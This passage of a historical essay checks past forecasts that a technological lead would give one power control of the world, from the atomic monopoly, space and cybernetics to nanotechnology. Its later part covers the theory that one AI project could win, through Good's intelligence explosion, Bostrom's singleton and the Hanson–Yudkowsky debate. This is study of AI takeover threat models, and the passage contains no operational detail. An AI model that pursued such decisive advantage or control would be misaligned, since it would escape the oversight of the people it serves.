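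Groves's main mistake was to underestimate Soviet industry. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, by the historian Vince Houghton, describes how Groves consulted the American companies that had built the bomb factories. A DuPont official told him that Soviet mechanics had let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June 1945 four industrialists gave the Interim Committee their own estimates. One thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, Washington. Another expected an electromagnetic plant for separating uranium to take at least three years to become fully operational, and a third expected a gas diffusion plant, which also separates uranium, to take at least ten.

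According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee was convinced that the United States had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities. Groves's estimate of twenty years was about twice the longest lead the committee inferred from this evidence. The Soviets also did not need every kind of plant. Their first bomb used plutonium, so they could test it before mastering gas diffusion. Houghton calls Groves's error mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do everything the way one's own side did.

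The obstacles Groves named were real. Gordin thinks they delayed the Soviet programme more than the physics did, but that Groves did not account for Stalin. Stalin was willing to impoverish civilians further to pay for the bomb, and he could take factories from Central and Eastern Europe. The Soviets also knew a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began.

Some of the forecasts are hard to compare because the forecasters did not say what they meant by "having the bomb". Gordin's list of possible meanings includes a working reactor, a first test and a sizeable stockpile. He also notes that many people kept saying "five years". Measured against the first Soviet test in August 1949, that forecast was one year too long when made in August 1945 and five years too long when made in the month of the test.

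### Forecasts about world politics

The philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing his article *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after Hiroshima. He wrote that the American advantage would not last long and that a later war with atomic bombs on both sides would wipe out every large city. He thought the best remedy was an international authority that owned all the bombs and controlled all the uranium, but he called this Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it.

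Russell then described a harsher alternative, in which the United States would use its temporary superiority to disarm every country that refused a close alliance with it. He predicted that if "one or two wars" were necessary, they would be short and America would win them. He thought this would produce a new League of Nations under American leadership, but he expected Washington to refuse out of respect for international justice. Over the next three years he went further and argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it rejected international control.

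Russell was right that the monopoly would be short and that Washington would not force the world to disarm. He was also right about the international authority. The United States proposed one in 1946 but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The verdict on his claim that the wars would be brief is *condition not met*, because the wars did not happen.

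In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that cheap, simple weapons such as muskets help ordinary people to resist, while expensive ones strengthen the state. He thought the bomb was so expensive that only three or four countries could make it. He expected the Soviets to have it within a few years, and two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world between them. They would not be able to conquer one another and would probably agree tacitly never to use the bomb on each other. He called this condition a "cold war".

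Most of Orwell's military forecast came true. The Soviets had the bomb within four years, neither superpower ever used it against the other, and China, his third super-state, tested one in 1964. His forecast of life under the super-states was much less accurate. He thought the bomb might rob subject peoples of all power to revolt, but Algeria won its independence from France in 1962, two years after the first French atomic test. He also feared that the super-states would be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he had no more idea than anyone else in 1945 of what would happen if one of them collapsed. Snowdon's *An introduction to Nineteen Eighty-Four* (2024) argues that Orwell was too pessimistic about the post-war world, particularly about the end of liberalism.

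Orwell took his map of the super-states from James Burnham, an American political theorist. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), Burnham argued that civilisation could survive atomic weapons only if a single power had a monopoly of them, and that this required a world empire. He thought only the United States and the Soviet Union could create one, and he wanted the United States to act first. The American monopoly ended two years later. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without either country having won a world empire, and several states have now had atomic weapons for decades without destroying civilisation. Burnham's forecast that civilisation would end unless one power controlled the bomb has therefore failed so far, but he set no deadline and was partly urging his readers to act, so a defender could say that the danger he described remains.

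### Orwell's audit of Burnham

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, published a year before that book, Orwell checked Burnham's earlier forecasts against events. He worked out when Burnham had written each one and what was happening in the war at the time.

| Written | Burnham's forecast | Events at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany will win, and will not attack the Soviet Union until it has beaten Britain | Germany had overrun western Europe | Germany attacked in June 1941 and lost the war |
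| Late 1941 | The Soviet Union will split, and its western half will join a German-led Europe | German troops were close to Moscow | The Soviet Union held together and took Berlin |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union will help Japan to avoid total defeat | The two countries had just signed a new treaty | The Soviet Union attacked Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter 1944–45 | The Soviet Union will conquer all of Eurasia | Soviet armies were advancing while the Western Allies were held up | The Soviet Union never controlled western Europe or most of southern Asia |

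Within five years Burnham had forecast both that Germany would dominate Russia and that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell concluded that Burnham always predicted more of whatever was already happening. Orwell blamed this on power worship: "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible." He thought the same habit led people to expect change to come much faster and more completely than it does. A forecaster might therefore be right about the direction of events but badly wrong about the timing.

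Orwell's audit of Burnham is unusually good for its time because Orwell listed specific claims and dated them. The dates show a pattern that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. Early in 1945, he also published a list of his own failed wartime predictions. But he checked only a handful of Burnham's forecasts and didn't compare them with those of other writers who had seen the same events. His psychological diagnosis is a guess, since a person can extend a trend too far without admiring whoever is ahead.

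Orwell's criticism of Burnham also applied to Orwell himself. He thought Burnham was probably right that the world had been drifting towards oligarchy for fifty years, and in *You and the Atom Bomb* he had projected that drift into the atomic age.

### Why the United States did not convert its lead

James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. He seems to have gained little by it. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blocked the land routes to the western half of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year. The United States also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these could not carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have helped to deter Stalin from attacking the supply aircraft or invading western Europe. If so, it protected the American position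 but did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. According to figures the government later declassified, the stockpile was 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg writes in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that these early bombs were stored unassembled, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. As late as 1948, only about thirty aircraft could drop them.

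Franck and colleagues had partly foreseen this. They expected a substantial stockpile to take five or six years, but thought rivals might catch up in three or four. On their figures, the monopoly could end before the United States had enough bombs to exploit it. They also warned that aircraft would have trouble delivering the bombs against a country whose people and industry were spread over a large territory.

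The Soviet army was the other military obstacle. It shrank from about 11 million men in 1945 to about 3 million in 1948, by Soviet figures. American forces shrank faster, from about 12 million to 1.6 million by mid-1947. American planners assumed that in a war the Soviets could overrun most of western Europe, even if the United States bombed Soviet cities.

The American government would also have struggled to win support for another war. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila and elsewhere protested that the army was not sending them home quickly enough. Truman himself was reluctant to use the bomb again. The day after Nagasaki he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and he told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing another 100,000 people. He later kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission. Although he had already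 used the bomb twice and his government planned to use it again if the Soviets attacked, he did not start a war to preserve the monopoly.

It is difficult to say whether scruples or military weakness did more to keep the United States from starting a war while it had the monopoly. Weakness probably mattered more in the first two or three years, when even a president without scruples would have had little to attack with. By 1949 the stockpile was much larger, and not starting a war was more a matter of choice.

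### Whether a more ruthless government could have won

One reader discussing Bostrom's idea of decisive strategic advantage under KatjaGrace's post suggested that the Manhattan Project might have given the United States such an advantage. A government without moral constraints, the reader argued, could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year, built more bombs while the Soviets were in disarray, and gone on to dominate the world. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from far worse in 1941 and 1942, when it lost much of its territory, army and industry. This reader added that Soviet air defences would have stopped some of the bombers, and that Stalin, who cared little about casualties, might have responded by occupying the rest of Europe.

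The figures support the reply, at least for the early years. By the end of 1941 Germany had occupied land that held about 40% of the Soviet population and more than half of Soviet coal and steel production. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the whole war. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, all of the Nagasaki type, and they could not have done comparable damage.

In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined the plan for a much larger attack, with atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the strikes would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by themselves force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The committee still wanted to use the bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

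But 1941 is an imperfect comparison. The Soviet Union fought Germany with American supplies and powerful allies, whereas in this war the United States would have been the enemy. The Soviet Union was also exhausted, with a famine in 1946 and 1947. American factories were out of reach of Soviet bombers for most of this period, and the United States had about 300 atomic bombs by 1950 and more than 1,000 by 1953. A government willing to keep bombing for years could perhaps have wrecked Soviet industry, and with it the bomb programme.

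Russell's brief wars therefore look unlikely, though a long and terrible one might have ended in an American victory. The United States would then have had to occupy the largest country in the world with an army it had mostly sent home, and probably reconquer western Europe as well. It would also have had to monitor every other industrial country for a new bomb programme. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world in this way, a small group inside it would have struggled to do so. The group would have needed the cooperation of bomber crews, factory workers, Congress and several million soldiers.

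## Computers, space and nanotechnology, 1948 to 2000

In 1948, a French friar forecast that computers might let a state outmaneuver everyone it governed. Over the next four decades, people made similar forecasts about space, Soviet planning, Japanese AI and molecular manufacturing. In the 1990s, many people forecast the opposite, that the internet would take power away from governments.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Verdict |
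|---|---|---|---|
| Dominique Dubarle, friar and logician | 1948 | A state with a "machine for governing" could beat every other player | Cannot be checked |
| Lyndon Johnson, senator | 1958 | Whoever controls space controls the Earth | Condition not met |
| Arthur Schlesinger, aide to President Kennedy | 1962 | Computer-run industry may give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage by 1970 | Failed |
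| Edward Feigenbaum, computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, writer | 1983 | Japan could win economic dominance through AI | Failed |
| Eric Drexler, engineer | 1986 | The first state with molecular assemblers could quickly build a decisive force | Condition not met |
| Bill Clinton and others | 1993 to 2000 | The internet will defeat censorship, even in China | Failed |

### Dubarle's machine for governing

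Dubarle's review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, and Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints it in full. In the book, Wiener, an American mathematician, treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject. It had been out for two months, and Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any true computers existed yet. Even so, Dubarle thought the new machines were probably more important than the atomic bomb.

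Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information about production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and predict what people would probably do next. Anti-aircraft predictors already did this for the movements of a pilot under fire. Dubarle thought government was a game in the mathematical sense, like chess but with more players and looser rules. In his view, a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game. It could make everyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using violence.

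Dubarle did not expect this soon. The machine would need a huge amount of information, and people would change their behaviour in response to each result, so the rules would shift while the machine was still calculating. American pollsters had just had this kind of trouble when they wrongly predicted that Truman would lose the election. Dubarle thought the predictions could be stable only if skilled players exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if the masses willingly left their decisions to a few leaders.

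In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener quoted the article at length and answered it. He feared that the machine "may be used by a human being or a block of human beings" to control the rest of humanity. He thought it was far too crude to take control by itself. This is an early statement of the difference between AI taking over and people using AI to take over. Wiener also thought that officials on both sides of the Cold War were already acting as a sort of governing machine by applying game theory mechanically.

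In France the article helped start a long discussion of cybernetics. Triclot argues that Dubarle's idea, without its nightmarish side, became one of the main French definitions of the computer, as a tool for managing organisations rationally.

Dubarle gave no date and no test for when a state has such a machine, so nobody can check his forecast, though he was right that it would not come soon. Pièces et main d'œuvre republished his article in 2021, when people had to scan a code to enter public places during the pandemic, and concluded that the machine now governs. That seems too generous to the forecast, because the codes controlled entry but did not predict what people would do next, and voters could still remove the government that had introduced them.

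### Johnson and the control of space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. George Reedy, an aide to Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson, urged Johnson to take up the issue. According to The Space Review, Reedy told him that the nation that conquered outer space would dominate the world, and that good politics and statesmanship might for once coincide. Johnson chaired six weeks of hearings. According to NASA's *60 years ago*, 73 expert witnesses gave more than 1,300 pages of testimony.

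On 7 January 1958 Johnson told his Democratic colleagues that the winners of the space race would be "masters of infinity" with "total control over the earth", as *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, recounts. Horace Busby, another aide, had written the speech, in which Johnson said that the masters of space could cause droughts and floods, change the tides and divert the Gulf Stream. That spring General Thomas White, the head of the Air Force, made a more sober version of the claim in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Control and National Security*, comparing control of space with the older need to control the seas and the air.

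President Eisenhower had already told the public that satellites had no direct effect on the nation's security for the time being. He had good reasons, because Sputnik made the Soviet lead look larger than it was. An American army rocket could have put a satellite into orbit a year or more before Sputnik, but the government had given the job to a separate scientific programme. The Soviet rocket was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make their instruments small and light.

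The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, cited in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, thinks most Americans did not panic over Sputnik. He attributes the alarm to politicians and journalists, and to a defence industry and a scientific community that stood to gain from more spending. The alarm still led Eisenhower to raise defence spending above the level he thought necessary, and Johnson to champion the 1958 law that created NASA.

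The United States landed men on the Moon in 1969 and by the 1990s was well ahead in military satellites. These satellites helped its forces find targets and guide weapons. No country gained the ability to redirect the Gulf Stream from orbit. Satellites also made it harder to surprise an opponent. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their missiles, because each could now count the other's launchers by satellite.

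The verdict is *condition not met*, because no country has been able to keep its rivals out of space. A stricter judge could count the American lead in space as control. In that case the forecast failed, because the United States did not gain control of the Earth.

### The alarm over Soviet cybernetics

Soviet newspapers denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but scientists rehabilitated it after Stalin's death. In October 1961 they published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in time for a Communist Party congress. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes this history in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). One contributor to the 1961 volume, the computer scientist Anatoly Kitov, wanted regional computer centres to collect economic data and a national network to link them into a single system for controlling the economy.

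The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. On 15 October 1962 its chief analyst on the subject, John Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might control whole complexes of Soviet industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

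President Kennedy had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, convene a panel of experts. The economist Kenneth Arrow, a member of the panel, judged that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing. He wrote that nobody had found a good use for the enormous amount of data the Soviets were collecting. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also worked with the panel, recalled that it had dismissed the CIA's report as "a fairy story". Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

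CIA analysts reported in 1964 that architects were already designing the Moscow headquarters of the Soviet computer network. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) stated that the party had made cybernetics an instrument of national policy, and the agency identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes of the network. But few of these centres had more than one machine, and no network linked them. The Moscow institute responsible for the idea had no building of its own, so when it received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable one, it put the machine in a local high school. Gerovitch thinks the analysts mistook scientists' enthusiasm for government policy.

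The most ambitious plan came later, partly because the Soviet leadership had noticed the American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. On 1 October 1970 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov presented his All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, to the Politburo. He wanted a pyramid of computer centres, with a main one in Moscow, up to 200 in other cities and as many as 20,000 local ones. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still have run the economy by plan rather than by market prices, but computer models would have sped up its decisions, and electronic money might have followed. Estimates of the cost range from 20 billion to 100 billion roubles.

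Soviet officials had strong reasons to dislike the proposed national computer network. A ministry's power depended on knowing more than anyone else about what its factories could produce, and a common network would have exposed that information to its superiors and to other ministries. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries as the main opponents, along with the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee, both of which feared losing influence. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, proposed more modest uses for computers, such as controlling the lights and music in hen houses. The Politburo rejected the national network and approved only local systems.

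The armed forces did not help either. In the mid-1960s economists had asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and that if the two cooperated neither would get any. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters finds that the institutions of the planned economy competed with one another in every attempt to build a national network between 1959 and 1989, whereas the ARPANET had well-managed state subsidies and researchers who worked together.

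In the 1970s each Soviet ministry built its own information system, incompatible with the rest. Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The second figure, equal to eight documents a day for every Soviet citizen, is hard to believe, but the number probably did rise. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce a flat iron. Dubarle had foreseen problems with the volume of information and with people reacting to the machine. Soviet officials did react, by falsifying reports to make their results look better.

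Schlesinger's forecast failed. He wrote only that the Soviets "may" have the new technology by 1970, but by then they had nothing close to it and were preparing to copy IBM's computers. The Soviet plan failed for domestic reasons, so we can't credit the American response with preventing a Soviet victory.

The alarm's effect on American research is less clear. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began to fund AI generously in 1963, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, was close to Wiesner and to members of the panel. The alarm could have influenced the funding through these friendships, but they don't prove that it did, and Licklider had been arguing for networks of interactive computers since 1960.

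### Japan's Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s Americans began to fear Japanese computers instead. Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in consumer electronics and were doing the same in memory chips. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. Engineers had classified the previous four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips, but the fifth would be distinguished by its ability to reason.

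The Japanese planned to give the computer facts and rules written in formal logic and let it work out the steps itself, whereas an ordinary program specifies each step. For example, a user could enter who everyone's parents are and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, then ask for anyone's grandchildren. Each step in such a deduction is one logical inference. Computers of the time could make 10,000 to 100,000 inferences per second, and the plan called for 100 million to 1 billion, using many processors at once. The planners also hoped for computers that could understand speech and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

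In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that the wealth of nations would soon depend more on knowledge than on land, labour or capital. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, had pioneered expert systems, programs that imitate specialists' judgement by applying hundreds of rules obtained from them. McCorduck had written a history of AI. They expected machines that could reason to produce and apply knowledge faster than people could. The country that built these machines first would, they argued, dominate the computer industry and gain an advantage in every other industry, since all of them used computers. Japan had a plan to build them and the United States did not, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck called for an American national centre for the new technology.

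They admitted that the plan was risky and relied on scientific breakthroughs arriving on schedule. Feigenbaum had also helped found companies that sold expert systems, so his business interests, as well as his expertise, inclined him to believe that this kind of AI was about to transform the economy.

MITI opened a research institute for the project, ICOT, in April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed researchers from the big electronics companies, preferring those under 35. The government spent roughly ¥54 billion, or about $400 million, over ten years. Early reports abroad had given a figure about twice as high because people expected the companies to contribute.

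Other countries reacted quickly:

| Programme | Start | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, a consortium of American companies | 1982 | Tens of millions of dollars a year from its members | Shared research on chips, software and AI |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years | Joint research by companies and universities |
| Strategic Computing, US Department of Defense | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Military AI, including a driverless vehicle and an assistant for pilots |
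| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over five years | Joint research across national borders |

The book could not have prompted MCC or Alvey, because when it came out MCC already existed and a British committee had already recommended Alvey. The announcement in Tokyo was enough to prompt them. Congress also relaxed antitrust law in 1984 so that competitors like the members of MCC could do research together. Strategic Computing and ESPRIT both had larger budgets than the Japanese project they were responses to. Even if the Japanese approach had worked, other countries would probably have caught up fairly soon.

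The project achieved too little to have much effect. By the time it ended in 1992, ICOT had built prototypes with up to 512 processors, which reached roughly the bottom of the target range for speed. But the prototypes needed their own programming language, and ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers had reason to buy a special machine. The researchers had largely given up on speech and translation years before. MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but found little demand. ICOT spent its last years adapting the programs to ordinary computers and closed in 1995.

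The Japanese project's theory of intelligence was a deeper problem than its hardware. Expert systems worked in narrow fields but failed just outside them, and each new rule took a specialist's time. Faster inference could not make up for missing knowledge. Later AI systems instead learned from large amounts of data, an approach that neither the Japanese planners nor Feigenbaum and McCorduck had made central to their plans. Programmes in other countries had similar troubles. Strategic Computing cut back its AI work in the late 1980s without building the intelligent machines it had promised.

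The book's forecast that Japan would dominate failed. Japan never had a lead in AI, and its economy stagnated after share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s. The conditional claim, that a country with a clear lead in AI would come to dominate economically, remained untested. Chips provide a rough substitute test. Japanese companies led the market in the late 1980s, with about half of world semiconductor sales, as every industry was coming to depend on chips. Japan became richer, but other countries still made their own economic decisions, and within ten years American companies were ahead again.

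Orwell complained that Burnham always predicted more of whatever was already happening. That criticism fits the alarm over Japan well. It fits Feigenbaum and McCorduck a little less well, because they explained how AI would produce the result, and their explanation was wrong at a specific point that others could check.

### Drexler's molecular assemblers

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous. It proposed an assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would put atoms or small groups of atoms in exact positions. It could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. Drexler concluded that a state that made this breakthrough could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed.

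He illustrated the speed with a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. The number of machines doubles each round, so after ten hours, or 36 rounds, there are about 69 billion. A rival who starts with the same machine one hour later is 3.6 rounds behind, so the leader has about twelve times as many machines for as long as both keep doubling. A one-day lead would give the leader about 10^26 times as many.

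The last number is absurd, because the leader would run out of raw material, energy or ways to get rid of heat long before that. Once the leader stopped growing, the rival would start to catch up. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage before reaching those limits, with weapon designs that worked without years of testing. Even so, a factory that copies itself would remove the long wait for a stockpile, an advantage the atomic monopoly lacked. The British mathematician I. J. Good had made a related argument in 1965 about machines that design better machines.

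Drexler also worried that rulers would no longer depend on their people, because automation could replace workers and soldiers, a concern Dean Ball later raised about AI. Drexler wanted democracies to cooperate to develop nanotechnology first, and to build defences before anyone built weapons.

Governments did not begin an assembler arms race. Drexler founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology, and in 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative with a budget of about half a billion dollars a year. Most of that money went into new materials and chemistry. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued from 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said the "fingers" holding the atoms would be too fat for the available space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already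 build complicated things with molecular machines. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict what systems like Drexler's would be able to do.

Forty years after the book, no one has built a general-purpose assembler. The verdict is *condition not met*, so the forecast counts neither for nor against the claim that a sudden technological lead brings military dominance. The lack of an assembler does count against predictions that the technology would arrive soon, though Drexler set no firm date.

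### The internet against the censors

Some forecasters expected new communications technology to make political control harder. In September 1993 the media owner Rupert Murdoch said that it was an "unambiguous threat to totalitarian regimes everywhere". He was referring to satellite television, and had just bought a network that broadcast to China. Within weeks the Chinese government banned private satellite dishes. That December *Time* quoted the programmer John Gilmore as saying that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it. In March 2000 President Clinton said that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem", and compared China's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

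The internet divides messages into packets that can take any open path, so the loss of one connection does not stop them. It also lets anyone publish to a large audience at almost no cost, which used to require a printing press or a transmitter. On this argument, governments would lose both their ability to block information and their advantage in spreading it. Clinton, who was urging Congress to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization, said that joining would speed up the change. China joined in December 2001.

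The technical part did not account for who controls the cables. Packets can go around a broken connection, but they can't avoid a state's filters if every path across the border runs through equipment that the state controls. In 1996, less than two years after China had joined the internet, the government required all international traffic to use officially approved gateways. It then filtered that traffic by address and keyword. It also made Chinese internet companies responsible for what their users posted, so they had to hire censors to keep their licences. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong the following year. The number of Chinese internet users meanwhile grew from about 22 million at the end of 2000 to more than 1.1 billion in 2024.

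China's censorship system does not try to stop all criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites and checked which ones the censors later removed. They reported in 2013 that harsh criticism of officials often survived, while posts that might bring people together for collective action usually disappeared, even when they supported the government. The leadership can learn from complaints which local officials are causing trouble, so the internet, which Clinton expected to weaken the government, gave it a better view of public opinion.

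Access to foreign news also matters less than the forecasters supposed. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free tools to bypass the filters and followed them for eighteen months. About half never activated the tools, and free access alone had almost no effect on how much politically sensitive news the students read. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit foreign news sites for a time, those students kept reading the sites afterwards and became more critical of the government. Censorship therefore works partly because people who have never seen the blocked material have little interest in it. The students attended elite universities, so the results may not hold for the rest of the country.

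The internet did sometimes help Chinese citizens against the state. After a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou in 2011, users spread pictures and questions faster than the censors could delete them, and the government had to investigate more openly. In November 2022, videos of protests against the pandemic lockdowns spread between cities in the same way, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. Neither episode threatened the Communist Party's monopoly on power, and Xi Jinping had further concentrated that power in his own hands by removing the limit on presidential terms in 2018.

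The forecast that the internet would disperse power failed in China. China is a hard test because few other governments had the money, engineers and domestic companies to build a comparable system of control. Weaker states found the internet much harder to control, and protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used it effectively in 2011. The forecasters wrongly assumed that the technology would disperse power by its nature. They underestimated how a determined government would respond, much as Douhet had underestimated air defence.

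## The theory that one AI project would win, 1965 to 2020

The forecasts about Soviet and Japanese computers assumed that people would go on designing the machines. Another theory, which dates from the 1960s, is about machines that design better machines. According to this theory, one AI project could turn a lead of a few months into control of the world. The full argument has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI.
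2. Their abilities then grow so fast that a short lead in time becomes a huge lead in ability.
3. Rivals can't copy, steal or rediscover the leader's advances quickly enough.
4. The leader's advantage is large enough to stop every rival.
5. The leader uses it.

I. J. Good proposed that AI could improve itself, and Nick Bostrom later added that one project might win. Since then, most of the disagreement has been about how much advantage a short lead gives and how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

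### Good's intelligence explosion

In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

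Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody has built one. If Good meant a probability just above 50%, his Brier score is about 0.25, and any higher probability would score worse. The verdict on his forecast of an intelligence explosion is *condition not met*, because that forecast depended on such a machine being built.

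The argument has a gap, because the improvements might get smaller each time. Suppose each improvement leads to another one k times as large. If k is 0.5 and the first improvement is worth 1, the next two are worth 0.5 and 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, the 25th improvement is about ten times as large as the first, and the total grows without limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), therefore treats Good's idea as a question about how fast a mind's intelligence grows when the mind uses it to improve itself.

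Good's argument also gives no reason to expect a single winner. If ten laboratories built ultraintelligent machines in the same month, each machine could start its own intelligence explosion.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom calls a world with one winner a "singleton", which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. He had already discussed the idea on a mailing list in late 1998, where he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether planning for the world after superintelligence was worthwhile. Yudkowsky thought that world could take care of itself.

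Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One route was for a single agency to gain a decisive lead through AI or the molecular nanotechnology that Drexler had described, and then stop everyone else from catching up. But Bostrom also counted a democratic world republic as a singleton, and even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else, so his estimate is not a forecast of takeover by one actor. Nobody can check the estimate because it has no deadline.

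He supported the forecast with the historical trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The recent evidence is mixed. Regional alliances have grown since 1945, but United Nations membership has also risen from 51 states to 193, largely because empires broke up.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the theory on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours. His main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same basic plan, yet humans took over the planet. He inferred that a few changes to the design of a mind could make an enormous difference.

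Hanson thought that humans succeeded mostly by sharing what they learned over a long time. In his view, economic growth comes from many small innovations made in different places, and these spread because firms copy one another, employees change jobs, and inventors usually earn more by selling an idea than by hiding it. He asked readers to imagine a company that wanted money to develop tools for making better tools, and planned to keep them all in-house until it could take over most of the economy. An investor would not believe this, and Hanson saw no reason to believe the same story about AI.

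His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in California developed the mouse and on-screen editing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own tools to build better ones. The tools were excellent, but in the 1970s many of his staff left for Xerox, and other companies made the money. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work, since people still did the thinking, and that an AI that improved its own thinking would be different.

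Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could trade parts. Yudkowsky expected rival AIs to have such different designs that knowledge from one would be useless to another. Hanson expected common standards, as in other mature industries. KatjaGrace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". He thought getting many details right mattered more.

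In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that simple designs can produce sudden jumps in ability. Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow task. Both had a point, but DeepMind's lead was short. The laboratory published its method, and about seven months later Facebook released a free program that won every game against four top professionals.

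The other development was the transformer, a design for language systems that Google researchers published in June 2017. It made a large difference, which counts against Hanson's remark about architecture. But OpenAI, a rival of Google, built its first GPT model on it within a year, as Hanson's view of leaks would predict. Neither case shows what would happen if a company kept such a discovery secret, or if an AI made it.

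### Why a few months might be enough

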